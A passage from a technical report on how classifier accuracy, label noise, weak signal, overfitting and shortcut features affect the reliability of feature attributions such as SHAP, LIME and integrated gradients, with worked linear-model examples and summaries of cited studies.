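# How classifier accuracy affects the reliability of feature attributions

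## What a feature attribution is and what it can be wrong about

A feature attribution assigns each feature of an input a number that measures how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email, the entries in a medical record or the atoms of a molecule. The procedure that computes the numbers is called an attribution method, or explainer. People use attributions to check a model before relying on it, to find its bugs, and sometimes to learn which features matter in the world outside the model. An attribution can mislead them by misrepresenting the model, or by correctly representing a model that has learned the wrong thing.

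A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by computing a score for each class and choosing the highest. Developers fit it to labelled examples and then test it on examples they held back. Test accuracy is the share of the held-back examples that it labels correctly.

Accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 molecules contain a certain pattern. A classifier that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of the 50. F1 is a stricter measure that combines precision (the share of flagged molecules that contain the pattern) with recall (the share of molecules with the pattern that the classifier flags). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The classifier that always predicts "no" has an F1 of 0. One that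 finds 40 of the 50 molecules and wrongly flags 10 others is 98% accurate and has an F1 of 0.8.

### Four ways to compute an attribution

A toy spam filter can show how the common methods work. Its score is f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if an email contains "free" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "prize". A third input, x₃, records the word "Tuesday", and the formula ignores it. The email to be explained contains all three words, so its score is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the product of two inputs as its running example.

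Gradient saliency measures how steeply the score changes when a feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivated it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, the paper used the derivative of the class score at the given image. In the spam filter, the slope along x₁ equals x₂, and the slope along x₂ equals x₁. Both are 1, so saliency gives (1, 1, 0).

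The slope can vanish where a feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, described a one-input network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 and stays flat once the input passes 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", moves in a straight line to the real input, averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

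IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With an empty email as the baseline x′, the slope along x₁ at a fraction α of the way from baseline to email is α, which averages ½. The attribution is (½, ½, 0), which sums to the rise in score from baseline to email. The attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline already contains "free", all the credit goes to "prize" and the attribution becomes (0, 1, 0).

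*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. In the toy filter, with an absent word set to 0, whichever of "free" and "prize" is added later is credited with the full point. Each is added later in half the orders, so SHAP also gives (½, ½, 0). An exact calculation requires every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million, so practical versions usually sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

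LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches features on and off at random, collects the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, with more weight on the variants closest to the original. The coefficients are the attribution. If all eight on-off combinations of the three words count equally, the fit gives (½, ½, 0) with a constant of −¼. The linear model then returns ¾ for an email that the classifier scores 1, because it approximates a product by a sum.

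These answers are all correct, but to different questions about the same function. The differences are larger on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Two standards of correctness

To grade an attribution, an evaluator needs to know which features should receive importance. The task ground truth is the set of features that determine the correct label under the rule that generated the data. The model ground truth is the set of features that the trained classifier uses, whether or not they determine the correct label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same distinction and uses the model ground truth, so an explainer succeeds if it describes how the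 model reached its prediction, including any spurious correlations it used.

Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier for which the two standards conflict. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. When it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, LIME attributed the prediction to the snow. That attribution is right by the model ground truth but wrong by the task ground truth, since snow does not determine whether an animal is a wolf.

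The attribution was still useful. After 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

*LIMEtree* (2020) casts some doubt on the LIME result for snow. LIME hides a patch of an image by painting over it, often in the patch's average colour, and snow painted in its average colour still looks like snow. This is a good objection to LIME's settings, but it weakens the example less, because Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the training photographs themselves and could see without an explainer that the classifier's answers followed the snow. Classifiers can also learn to rely on the background when the training set wasn't designed to make them do so. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*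 (2026) reports that an image model labelled a jay as a little blue heron, apparently because most herons in the training images stood in wetland.

An attribution can meet one standard and fail the other even when the classifier is highly accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of those accidental cues scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

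A classifier can reach perfect accuracy without using every feature relevant to the task. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and trained a network that reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful attribution for that network would miss half of the task ground truth.

Real data seldom come with either list, which makes explainers hard to test. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets to create a known ground truth. Zhang and colleagues object to this general approach because a network is not guaranteed to learn the features the designer planted, so they set their network's weights by hand. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the model ground truth directly by removing one component of a synthetic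 input and recording the change in the model's output.

The right standard depends on what the attribution is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of SHAP. The interventional version credits only features that the model uses, while the observational version also spreads credit to features correlated with them. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change this bank's decision, and the interventional version did better for that purpose. When the researchers set each applicant's top-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much further with its rankings. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response, the observational version recovered more of the 40.

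The same tolerance for correlated features can also assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index, and the observational version still assigned importance to body mass index. This is clearly wrong by the model ground truth. Being "true to the data" also differs slightly from meeting the task standard, because a feature can correlate with a cause of the label without being a cause itself.

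### Classifier or explainer

Here, a classifier is sound if it uses the features in the task ground truth, and an explainer is sound if its attributions match the model ground truth. Either can be unsound while the other is sound. A sound classifier and the snow-based one both correctly label a photograph of a wolf in snow. An observer would see the following for that photograph.

| | Sound explainer | Faulty explainer |
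|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier (uses the animal) | Importance on the animal; looks right | Often importance on the snow or scattered about; looks wrong |
| Faulty classifier (uses the snow) | Importance on the snow; looks wrong, yet describes the classifier correctly | Anything; if it falls on the animal, it looks right and hides the fault |

Importance on the snow may thus come from a good explainer applied to a bad classifier or from a bad explainer applied to a good one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) state in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single visual inspection cannot tell these cases apart. Importance on the animal is also inconclusive, because an explainer that only traced outlines would highlight the animal for any classifier. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that a third of the papers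 introducing an explanation method supported it only with such anecdotal examples.

Scoring attributions numerically instead of judging them by eye does not help if the score uses the wrong standard. A score that measures how much importance falls on the animal will be low for a faithful explanation of the snow-based classifier and high for an unfaithful one. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no empirical evaluation they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or the side effects of altering the input, so they relied on axioms instead. Later tests separate these causes better, mostly by deliberately changing the model or the data.

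In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) classify failures more broadly. They hold that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands the result. They separate user-specific failures, which arise from the inferences people draw, from system-specific failures, which arise in the model or the explainer.

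Among the system-specific failures, they call an explanation misleading when the prediction is wrong or the explainer is unfaithful. They call explanations contradictory when parts of one explanation conflict, when one explainer gives different answers for cases that should match, or when several explainers disagree. Random sampling inside the explainer can cause this kind of instability, but so can a model whose behaviour changes abruptly between similar inputs.

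The typology is useful because it treats the prediction system and the explainer separately. But its test for the prediction system is too lenient for this report. Bove and colleagues count the model as failing when its prediction is inaccurate. In the wolf-in-snow example, the label is correct and the attribution may be faithful, even though the classifier has learned the wrong cue.

### What there is to measure

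A false positive attribution assigns importance to a feature that is irrelevant under the stated ground truth. This differs from a classifier's false positive, which is a wrong label. The ground truth has to be stated because the same attribution can be a false positive under one ground truth and not under another. Even then, relevance can be subtle, since some features with no statistical link to the label help a model by cancelling noise in other features.

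An attribution score measures how good an attribution is. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose that "free" and "prize" determine whether an email is spam, but a trained filter uses "free" and "Tuesday". An explainer assigns an importance of 0.5 to "free", 0.3 to "Tuesday", 0.2 to "prize" and 0 to "hello". Under the task ground truth, three of the four relevant-irrelevant pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Under the model ground truth, all four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 1. Zhang and colleagues instead adapt precision, recall and F1 to attributions. Their precision is the share of total importance that falls on relevant features, which here is 0.7 under the task ground truth and 0.8 under the model ground truth.

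Attribution variance is how much the attributions for the same input change when the training data, the random seed or the explainer's sampling changes. It doesn't by itself measure correctness, because an explainer that returned the same wrong numbers every time would have no variance but a poor score. It also differs from the spread of attribution scores, which is how much the grades given to attributions vary across inputs, methods or runs. Attributions can also disagree when the kind of model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons on 24 datasets and identified the kind of model as the main driver of disagreement between the attributions of models with equivalent predictions.

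Classifier accuracy raises three questions about feature attributions. Do attributions for less accurate classifiers have more variance and more false positives? Why do attribution scores spread out as tasks get harder? When a score is poor, how can an evaluator tell whether the explainer or the classifier has failed?

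## Why a weak classifier can give noisy attributions, and which weaknesses matter

An attribution can be noisy even when the explainer is perfectly accurate, because a classifier fitted to limited data puts some weight on irrelevant features by chance, and the attribution reflects that weight. In a linear model, we can calculate the size of this weight with simple algebra.

### Accidental weight in a linear model

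Suppose that an outcome y is a weighted sum of p features plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

The features are independent and standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise ε is normal with standard deviation σ. An analyst fits the weights to n examples by least squares and uses the sign of the fitted sum to predict the sign of y, which makes the model a two-class classifier.

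A feature whose true weight is 0 almost never gets a fitted weight of exactly 0, because in any finite sample the noise correlates slightly with the feature by chance. The typical size of this error is the standard error, which is about σ/√n when n is much larger than p. *Unveiling Population Heterogeneity in Health Risks Posed by Environmental Hazards* uses the same relation to test whether an effect is real, in which the ratio of an effect to its standard error grows with √n and shrinks as the unexplained variation grows.

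The fitted weight of an irrelevant feature is therefore a normal variable centred on 0. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so an irrelevant feature gets an average absolute weight of about 0.8σ/√n. With m irrelevant features, and k relevant ones that each have a true weight of b, the irrelevant features' share of the total absolute weight is about

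share = (0.8mσ/√n) / (0.8mσ/√n + kb)

as long as b is at least two or three standard errors. The formula applies to attributions as well as weights. In this model, the SHAP value of a feature is its fitted weight times its distance from its mean, so averaging absolute SHAP values over many inputs gives the same share.

With 5 relevant features weighted 0.5 each, 15 irrelevant features, 500 examples and σ = 1, the standard error is 1/√500, or 0.045. Each irrelevant feature gets an average attribution of 0.036, so all fifteen get 0.54, compared with 2.5 for the relevant features. The irrelevant features' share of the total is 0.54/3.04, or about 18%.

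Noise also limits how accurate any classifier can be. The relevant features contribute a variance of 5 × 0.5² = 1.25. Even a classifier with the true weights would get the sign of y wrong whenever the noise pushed y across zero, so it would be right with probability 1 − arctan(σ/√1.25)/π. That is 77% for σ = 1. Raising σ to 4 lowers this accuracy to 59% and raises the irrelevant share to 46%.

More data can make attributions less noisy even when accuracy stays low. If the analyst keeps σ at 4 but collects 8,000 examples, the standard error is 4/√8,000, or 0.045 again. The irrelevant share returns to 18%, although the best possible accuracy is still 59%.

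| Noise (σ) | Examples (n) | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of the fitted model | Irrelevant share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 76.8% | 76.2% | 18% |
| 4 | 500 | 58.7% | 57.0% | 46% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 58.7% | 58.5% | 18% |

The attributions of the two fitted models with σ = 4 differ by a factor of 2.5, but their accuracies differ by only 1.5 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 examples, chance alone moves a measured accuracy by about that much, so an evaluator could easily fail to tell the models apart by accuracy.

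Two models can have the same accuracy but place very different shares of their weight on irrelevant features. With σ = 1 and only 47 examples, the fitted model is right about 70% of the time, and nearly half of its weight is on irrelevant features. With so few examples, the standard error is closer to σ/√26 than to σ/√47. With σ = 1.54 and 10,000 examples, accuracy is again about 70%, but the irrelevant share is 7%.

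Estimation error, the gap between the fitted model and the best model of its kind, determines how noisy the attributions are. If the analyst drew a new sample and refitted the model, every weight, including those on irrelevant features, would move by about one standard error. Low accuracy is therefore a warning of noisy attributions only to the extent that estimation error causes the low accuracy.

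With σ = 4 and 500 examples, the irrelevant share is 46%, but a relevant feature still outranks an irrelevant one about 95% of the time (an AUROC of 0.95). The share is large because it sums fifteen small weights, so it matters less for some purposes, such as ranking features. The attributions to irrelevant features are false positives by the task ground truth but not by the model ground truth, because the fitted model does use those features a little.

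Real classifiers can fit less noise or more noise than the algebra predicts. A fitting method that penalises large or numerous weights can set many accidental ones to zero. A neural network has far more parameters than features, which gives it more ways to fit noise. For such models, the algebra is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

### The accuracy ceiling

The best possible accuracy in the table, called the accuracy ceiling, is 1 minus the Bayes error. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. The best guess for x is the more probable class, which is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs.

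*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) includes mislabelled samples and measurement noise among the causes of Bayes error, the error that even the ideal classifier would make. For most real problems nobody knows the ideal classifier, so developers can spend a long time trying to beat an accuracy limit they have already reached. Not knowing the limit also makes it hard to judge attributions from accuracy alone. A classifier that is 59% accurate may have excellent attributions if the limit is 59%, but if the limit is 95%, something has gone wrong in the fitting and its attributions are suspect.

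If soft labels (class probabilities instead of single classes) are available, an evaluator can estimate the ceiling without training a classifier. For example, an input has a soft label of 0.7 when seven annotators out of ten choose class 1. If three inputs have soft labels of 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the less likely class has probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the estimated Bayes error is their average, 13%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) develops this approach. The method uses only the soft labels, so it works as well for images with a million pixels as for a table with three columns, but the labels have to be good. A test score close to or above the estimated ceiling suggests that the model has trained on the test set.

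Most datasets have one hard label per input, so the evaluator has to reason from the probable causes of low accuracy. These causes affect attributions very differently.

### Too little data

A shortage of training data increases estimation error without changing the accuracy ceiling. In the linear model, cutting the training set to a quarter doubles the size of the accidental weights and quadruples the variance of every fitted weight. Attribution variance and false positives should therefore both rise. This is easy to test by training the same classifier on random subsets of different sizes while keeping the test set fixed.

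Adding irrelevant features has a similar effect, because the same number of examples must now determine more weights. *Table2Image* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides a clean way to do this with tabular data. It leaves the original columns unchanged and appends columns of random numbers, equal to 5% to 20% of the original number of features. The random numbers are drawn separately for the training and test sets, so nothing a model learns from them can help it at test time.

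*RoSHAP* (2026) simulates a severe shortage of data, with 600 examples and 1,000 features, of which only 10 carry signal. A single SHAP run could miss some of the ten. Refitting on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and combining the results placed eight of them in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked of the ten was still 85th. With only ten resamples, the lowest was 317th. Resampling averages out some of the chance variation, but it reuses the same 600 examples, so it can't supply evidence that they lack.

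Test accuracy may not reflect any of this. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish influenza-infected cells from uninfected ones, using 60 samples with measurements of 138 metabolites (small molecules) and 4,896 proteins. The networks processed metabolites and proteins in separate branches and then combined the two. The researchers added up to 4,000 random features to the metabolites, trained ten networks for each number of added features, and compared the SHAP rankings of the real features with the rankings from the original data.

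The more random features they added, the further the rankings drifted, while test performance stayed almost perfect. They then resized the branches to suit the enlarged input. With the smaller of two starting sizes for the protein branch, resizing kept the rankings much more stable but lowered test performance, so the less accurate networks had the steadier attributions. With the larger starting size, the networks that kept their size were steadier instead.

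Claborne and colleagues suspect that the networks exploited chance patterns in the random features and that a smaller network is less able to do this, which is consistent with the linear model. But the task was also very easy. When many molecules separate infected from uninfected cells, a network can reach perfect accuracy with any of several sets of them, so the ranking can change without becoming less correct. The study measured how much the rankings changed, but it had no ground truth for measuring their error.

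A shortage of data can affect some inputs more than others, because some regions of the input space have few training examples. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that SHAP shifts importance to noise features on inputs where the model is uncertain for lack of evidence.

### Random errors in the labels

Suppose that someone flips each label in a two-class dataset with probability ρ, regardless of the input. An input that belonged to class 1 with probability η now carries that label with probability

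η̄ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) sets out. With 20% of labels flipped, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.26. Everything moves towards one half and nothing crosses it, so the best classifier is the same as before. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the result to K classes, where the best classifier survives until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1)/K.

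Label errors that depend on the class are more harmful. If a medical registry misses 40% of true cases and contains no false ones, a patient with a 70% chance of having the disease has only a 42% chance of being recorded as having it. The best classifier for the registry then wrongly predicts no disease for that patient, however many records it learns from.

Random label flips also increase the amount of training data needed. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives how many examples are enough for a branch of a decision tree to keep the correct majority class. This number grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies it by 2.8, 30% by 6 and 40% by 25.

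Results for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to classify tables of data, follow the same pattern. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that with 30% of the training labels flipped, the network nearly matched the best possible classifier once it had 5,000 examples. With small training sets, it performed much worse when 40% of the labels were flipped than when 30% were. Random label errors should therefore add variance and false positives mainly when training data are scarce.

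To vary label errors alone, Lee and colleagues change between 5% and 20% of the training labels to a different class chosen at random, and leave the test labels clean. Flipping 20% of the test labels too would lower a perfect classifier's measured accuracy to 80% without changing the classifier. At the extreme, completely random labels leave nothing to learn, which makes them useful for testing explainers.

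The best-known experiment on label errors and attributions concerns graph neural networks, which classify graphs, or sets of connected nodes such as the atoms of a molecule. In *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023) flipped training labels in two real and two synthetic datasets. They trained two kinds of network, GCN and GIN, and explained them with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They graded the explanations by fidelity, which is how far the predicted probability drops when the part of the graph that the explainer marks as important is removed.

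Flipping up to 25% of labels barely changed accuracy on most datasets, but it often cut fidelity by half or more. On BA-Multi-Shapes, a dataset of 1,000 random graphs with a small pattern attached to each, GIN's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.5%, while GNNExplainer's fidelity fell from 0.488 to 0.206. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a classifier can be robust to label noise even when its explanations are not.

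That conclusion is too strong for much of their data. They noticed that noisy labels make the network less confident, and fidelity is a difference between two probabilities. By the equation for flipped labels, this difference is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, because the added ρ cancels. So at 25% noise, an explainer that marked exactly the same nodes as before would lose half of its fidelity. The table compares this prediction with the results for GIN and GNNExplainer on BA-Multi-Shapes.

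| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Fidelity expected from lower confidence alone | Fidelity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 20% | 96.0% | 0.293 | 0.218 |
| 25% | 98.5% | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0 | 0.002 |
| 75% | 0.5% | 0.244 | 0.217 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.488 | 0.480 |

Lower confidence accounts for most of the loss in fidelity. It also explains why fidelity recovers once more than 50% of the labels are wrong. When every label in a two-class dataset is wrong, the dataset still contains all its original information, but with the classes swapped. The network learns the right features even though its accuracy is zero, and its explanations score about as well as they did with clean labels.

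Some explanations did deteriorate. On the same dataset and network, PGExplainer's fidelity fell from 0.281 to 0.051 at 20% noise, while accuracy stayed at 98.5%. Lower confidence would explain a drop only to 0.169. PGExplainer must itself be trained, and these figures are averages of three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the loss.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) provides later, indirect evidence. It studied networks that first predict concepts that people have names for, then use those concepts to predict the label. On photographs of birds, 40% noise in the annotations lowered the accuracy of the concept predictions from 96.5% to 85.4%. A score for how well the network's internal representation matched the true concepts fell by about 7% for every additional 10 points of noise. Both measures compare the network with a known truth, so loss of confidence alone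 can't explain their decline, although it can explain a fall in fidelity. However, they concern concepts rather than input features. Repeating the graph experiment and scoring the marked nodes against the planted pattern would be more informative than either study.

### Weak signal

A signal is weak when the relevant features determine only a small part of the outcome, as with σ = 4 in the linear model. The highest achievable accuracy then stays low however much data is available, but the attributions are noisy only until there is enough data.

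An experimenter can change signal strength alone by fixing the weights and adjusting the noise. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* does this by setting the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance that the features contribute divided by the variance of the noise) to 1 or 5. In the linear example, the ratio is 1.25 when σ = 1 but only 0.08 when σ = 4, far below both of the paper's settings.

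Explainers tend to recover the relevant features better as the signal gets stronger, though sometimes only slightly. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) simulated 1,000 examples in which combinations of features determined the outcome. In one setting, raising the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, increased the AUROC of one of the paper's own importance measures from 0.92 to 0.96. The choice of explainer mattered much more. In the same setting, the paper's measures ranked every relevant combination in their top ten in practically all simulations, while the version of SHAP for tree models did so in fewer than 1% at any signal strength. In another setting, SHAP's success rate rose from 1% to 15% as the signal increased.

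*ChaosMining* (2024) was an early attempt to vary such conditions systematically. Its simplest datasets came from 15 formulas, each using 1 to 10 features, and the researchers added irrelevant features to the data. The standard set-up had 10,000 examples, 100 irrelevant features, very little label noise and a small neural network that predicted the formula's value. The researchers changed one element at a time and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They then ranked the features with four attribution methods and counted how many of the predictive ones appeared at the top.

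The attributions got better or worse along with the network's predictions. Predictions improved with fewer irrelevant features, less label noise and more examples. Wider networks predicted worse, possibly because the extra units memorised noise. Plain gradient saliency ranked the features best, although integrated gradients gave values closer to the correct attributions.

The results on the benchmark's images were similar. The researchers pasted small photographs of animals and vehicles, each covering 2% of the final image, onto backgrounds of either random noise or flowers. Networks and attribution methods both did better with the flowers, and better still when the small photograph was always in the centre. Two of the eight networks never did better than guessing.

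*ChaosMining* summarises this as a positive correlation between the quality of attributions and how well the model generalises, which doesn't show that low accuracy makes attributions unreliable. For the formulas, the benchmark measured performance by comparing predictions with the formula's true values, so the score reflects estimation error and hardly depends on the ceiling. The benchmark also uses "low signal-to-noise ratio" to mean a large number of irrelevant features, which is closer to a shortage of data than to a large σ. The correlation is therefore what the linear model predicts. The benchmark has no counterpart to the case with σ = 4 and 8,000 examples, where the ceiling is low but the weights are well estimated.

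Noise can also weaken attributions by reducing the importance given to relevant features. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) trained decision trees on 1,000 synthetic examples in which the label depended on a combination of two features. Noise reduced the importance every explainer gave these features. LIME was among the methods least affected by noise, but methods of its type, which fit a simpler model to the classifier, also gave too much importance to irrelevant features, so an explainer can be insensitive to noise because it is consistently wrong.

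### A model that cannot express the rule

Some classifiers are inaccurate because no setting of their parameters would reproduce the rule. Suppose the outcome is the product x₁x₂ of two independent standardised features, as in the toy spam filter but with values on both sides of zero. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 0. With unlimited data, its attributions are perfectly stable, but they assign no importance to the two features that determine the outcome.

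The part of the outcome that the linear model can't express also acts as noise. In this example it adds 1 to the noise variance, so with limited data all the accidental weights are larger, though they still shrink as n increases. The problem is worse when an irrelevant feature correlates with the missing part. If the outcome depends on x₁² and another feature tends to be large whenever x₁² is, a linear model will put weight on that feature as a stand-in for x₁², and more data will make the estimate of that weight more precise rather than shrink it to zero.

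Changing the model while keeping the data fixed isolates this weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) does this, although it studies classifiers that may decline to answer and doesn't compute attributions. Its data are two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. It adds noise at four levels to make the crescents overlap, which lowers the best accuracy any classifier can reach. It also replaces a small neural network with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line between the classes. Both changes hurt performance, and making them separately shows how much each contributes.

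A network's architecture can make its attributions unreliable without lowering its accuracy. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) cites work by Koo and Eddy in which accurate networks had attributions that failed to match a known feature. The cause was the size of the network's filters and the way it pooled their outputs, which determined whether a first-layer filter learned a whole feature or only a fragment. More data does not remove differences of this kind. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* gives a theoretical argument that more data or better tuning would not end the disagreement between models of different kinds either.

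### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the noise in its training examples along with the pattern. This is also estimation error, but it comes from the model's flexibility as well as the sample size. Overfitting should raise both variance and false positives. An experimenter can vary it by growing deeper trees or training a network for longer on the same data, as long as even the most restricted version can express the rule.

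Decision trees give the clearest examples. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), earlier work found that irrelevant features gain importance especially in deep trees with small leaves, where only a few examples decide each split. Features with many distinct values are the most prone to this, because they offer the most places to split. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) showed this with a forest of trees trained on Titanic passenger data. SHAP gave importance to each passenger's ID number, even though it has no bearing on survival.

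Each tree in a forest trains on a random part of the data. The spurious importance disappeared when the analysis used only passengers that a tree had not seen and multiplied each SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging. Accidental contributions are as likely to push towards the wrong outcome as the right one, so they cancel. For the same reason, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) computes SHAP values on a separate set of examples that it does not use to train, select or test models.

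These corrections apply to averages over many inputs. A forest that splits on ID numbers uses the ID number when it classifies a single passenger, so a faithful attribution for that passenger has to include it.

Statistical tests on the training data don't reliably reveal when a model's estimates are poor. In *Unveiling Population Heterogeneity in Health Risks Posed by Environmental Hazards*, a network estimated people's vulnerability. The effect it found stayed highly significant on the training data even as its estimates became less accurate, but on held-out data it lost significance once the correlation between the estimates and the true values fell below about 0.6.

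Overfitting is also easy to mistake for a low ceiling on achievable accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested five attribution methods on three synthetic tasks with 5,000 examples and 20 features, of which 5 or 6 were relevant. The network was 92% accurate on a linear task, 85% on a nonlinear one and 84% on one that depended on interactions between features. SHAP placed 16%, 41% and 50% of its attribution on irrelevant features in these tasks, and LIME placed 17%, 62% and 63%. An even spread over all features would have placed 70% to 75% there.

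Some of the training labels in Katakam's experiment were deliberately wrong, so the network, which reached 100% accuracy on the training data, had memorised the errors. Katakam attributes the lower accuracy on the two harder tasks to label noise and cites the perfect training accuracy as evidence that the gap is irreducible. That doesn't follow, because the network may well be below the highest achievable accuracy, and one that memorised less might score higher and put less weight on irrelevant features. The share of SHAP attribution given to irrelevant features also differed between the two harder tasks, even though their accuracy was nearly the same. Because both the rule and the accuracy changed from task to task, the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

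Attributions can highlight irrelevant features that the model hardly uses. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a network trained on images after a fixed patch of every image was replaced with random noise. Gradient saliency highlighted the patch, although the noise hardly affected test accuracy. The paper argues that irrelevant signals pass through the network's layers and show up in the gradient, even though they contribute little to the final decision. If so, part of the noise in the attributions comes from the explanation method, and a better-fitted classifier would not remove all of it.

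### A shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended rule, like the snow behind the wolves. It reliably produces attributions that are false positives under the task ground truth. More data from the same source only confirm the association, and attribution variance can be very low. Held-out accuracy also stays high until the classifier is tested on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

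Lee and colleagues create shortcuts by adding one feature that agrees with the label for a chosen share of the training examples, from 60% to 100%, and is random at test time. They can also multiply the feature's values by a constant to make the shortcut easier or harder for a model to learn.

*Feature salience* (2026) uses a watermark with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The watermark predicts the class in one version of the training set, predicts it no better than chance in another, and is absent from a third, where it appears only at test time. Comparing the three shows whether the watermark is rated important because it is a shortcut or merely because it is conspicuous. Results from the version with the uninformative watermark need careful interpretation, because a classifier may still use the watermark as a suppressor variable, to cancel the disturbance it causes in the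 pixels underneath.

Retraining the classifier on fresh samples shows whether a feature gets weight because it is a shortcut or because of random estimation error. Random error gives weight to different irrelevant features each time, while a shortcut keeps its weight.

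## Measuring how much attributions vary, and why

Retraining a classifier many times also shows how large its random error is. The evaluator explains the same inputs after each training run and measures how much the attributions change. Running LIME with more samples won't remove variation caused by changes in the classifier, so the evaluator needs to know how much the training data, the random seed and the explainer's sampling each contribute.

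### Splitting the variance by source

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the test inputs and keep them fixed throughout.
2. Draw several training sets from the remaining data. The bootstrap does this by picking examples at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original.
3. Train several classifiers on each training set, each with a new random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights).
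4. Run the explainer several times on each classifier, again with new seeds.

Let A be the attribution of one feature of one test input, D the training set and S the training seed. The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into the average variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Applying it twice gives

Var(A) = E[Var(A | D, S)] + E[Var(E[A | D, S] | D)] + Var(E[A | D])

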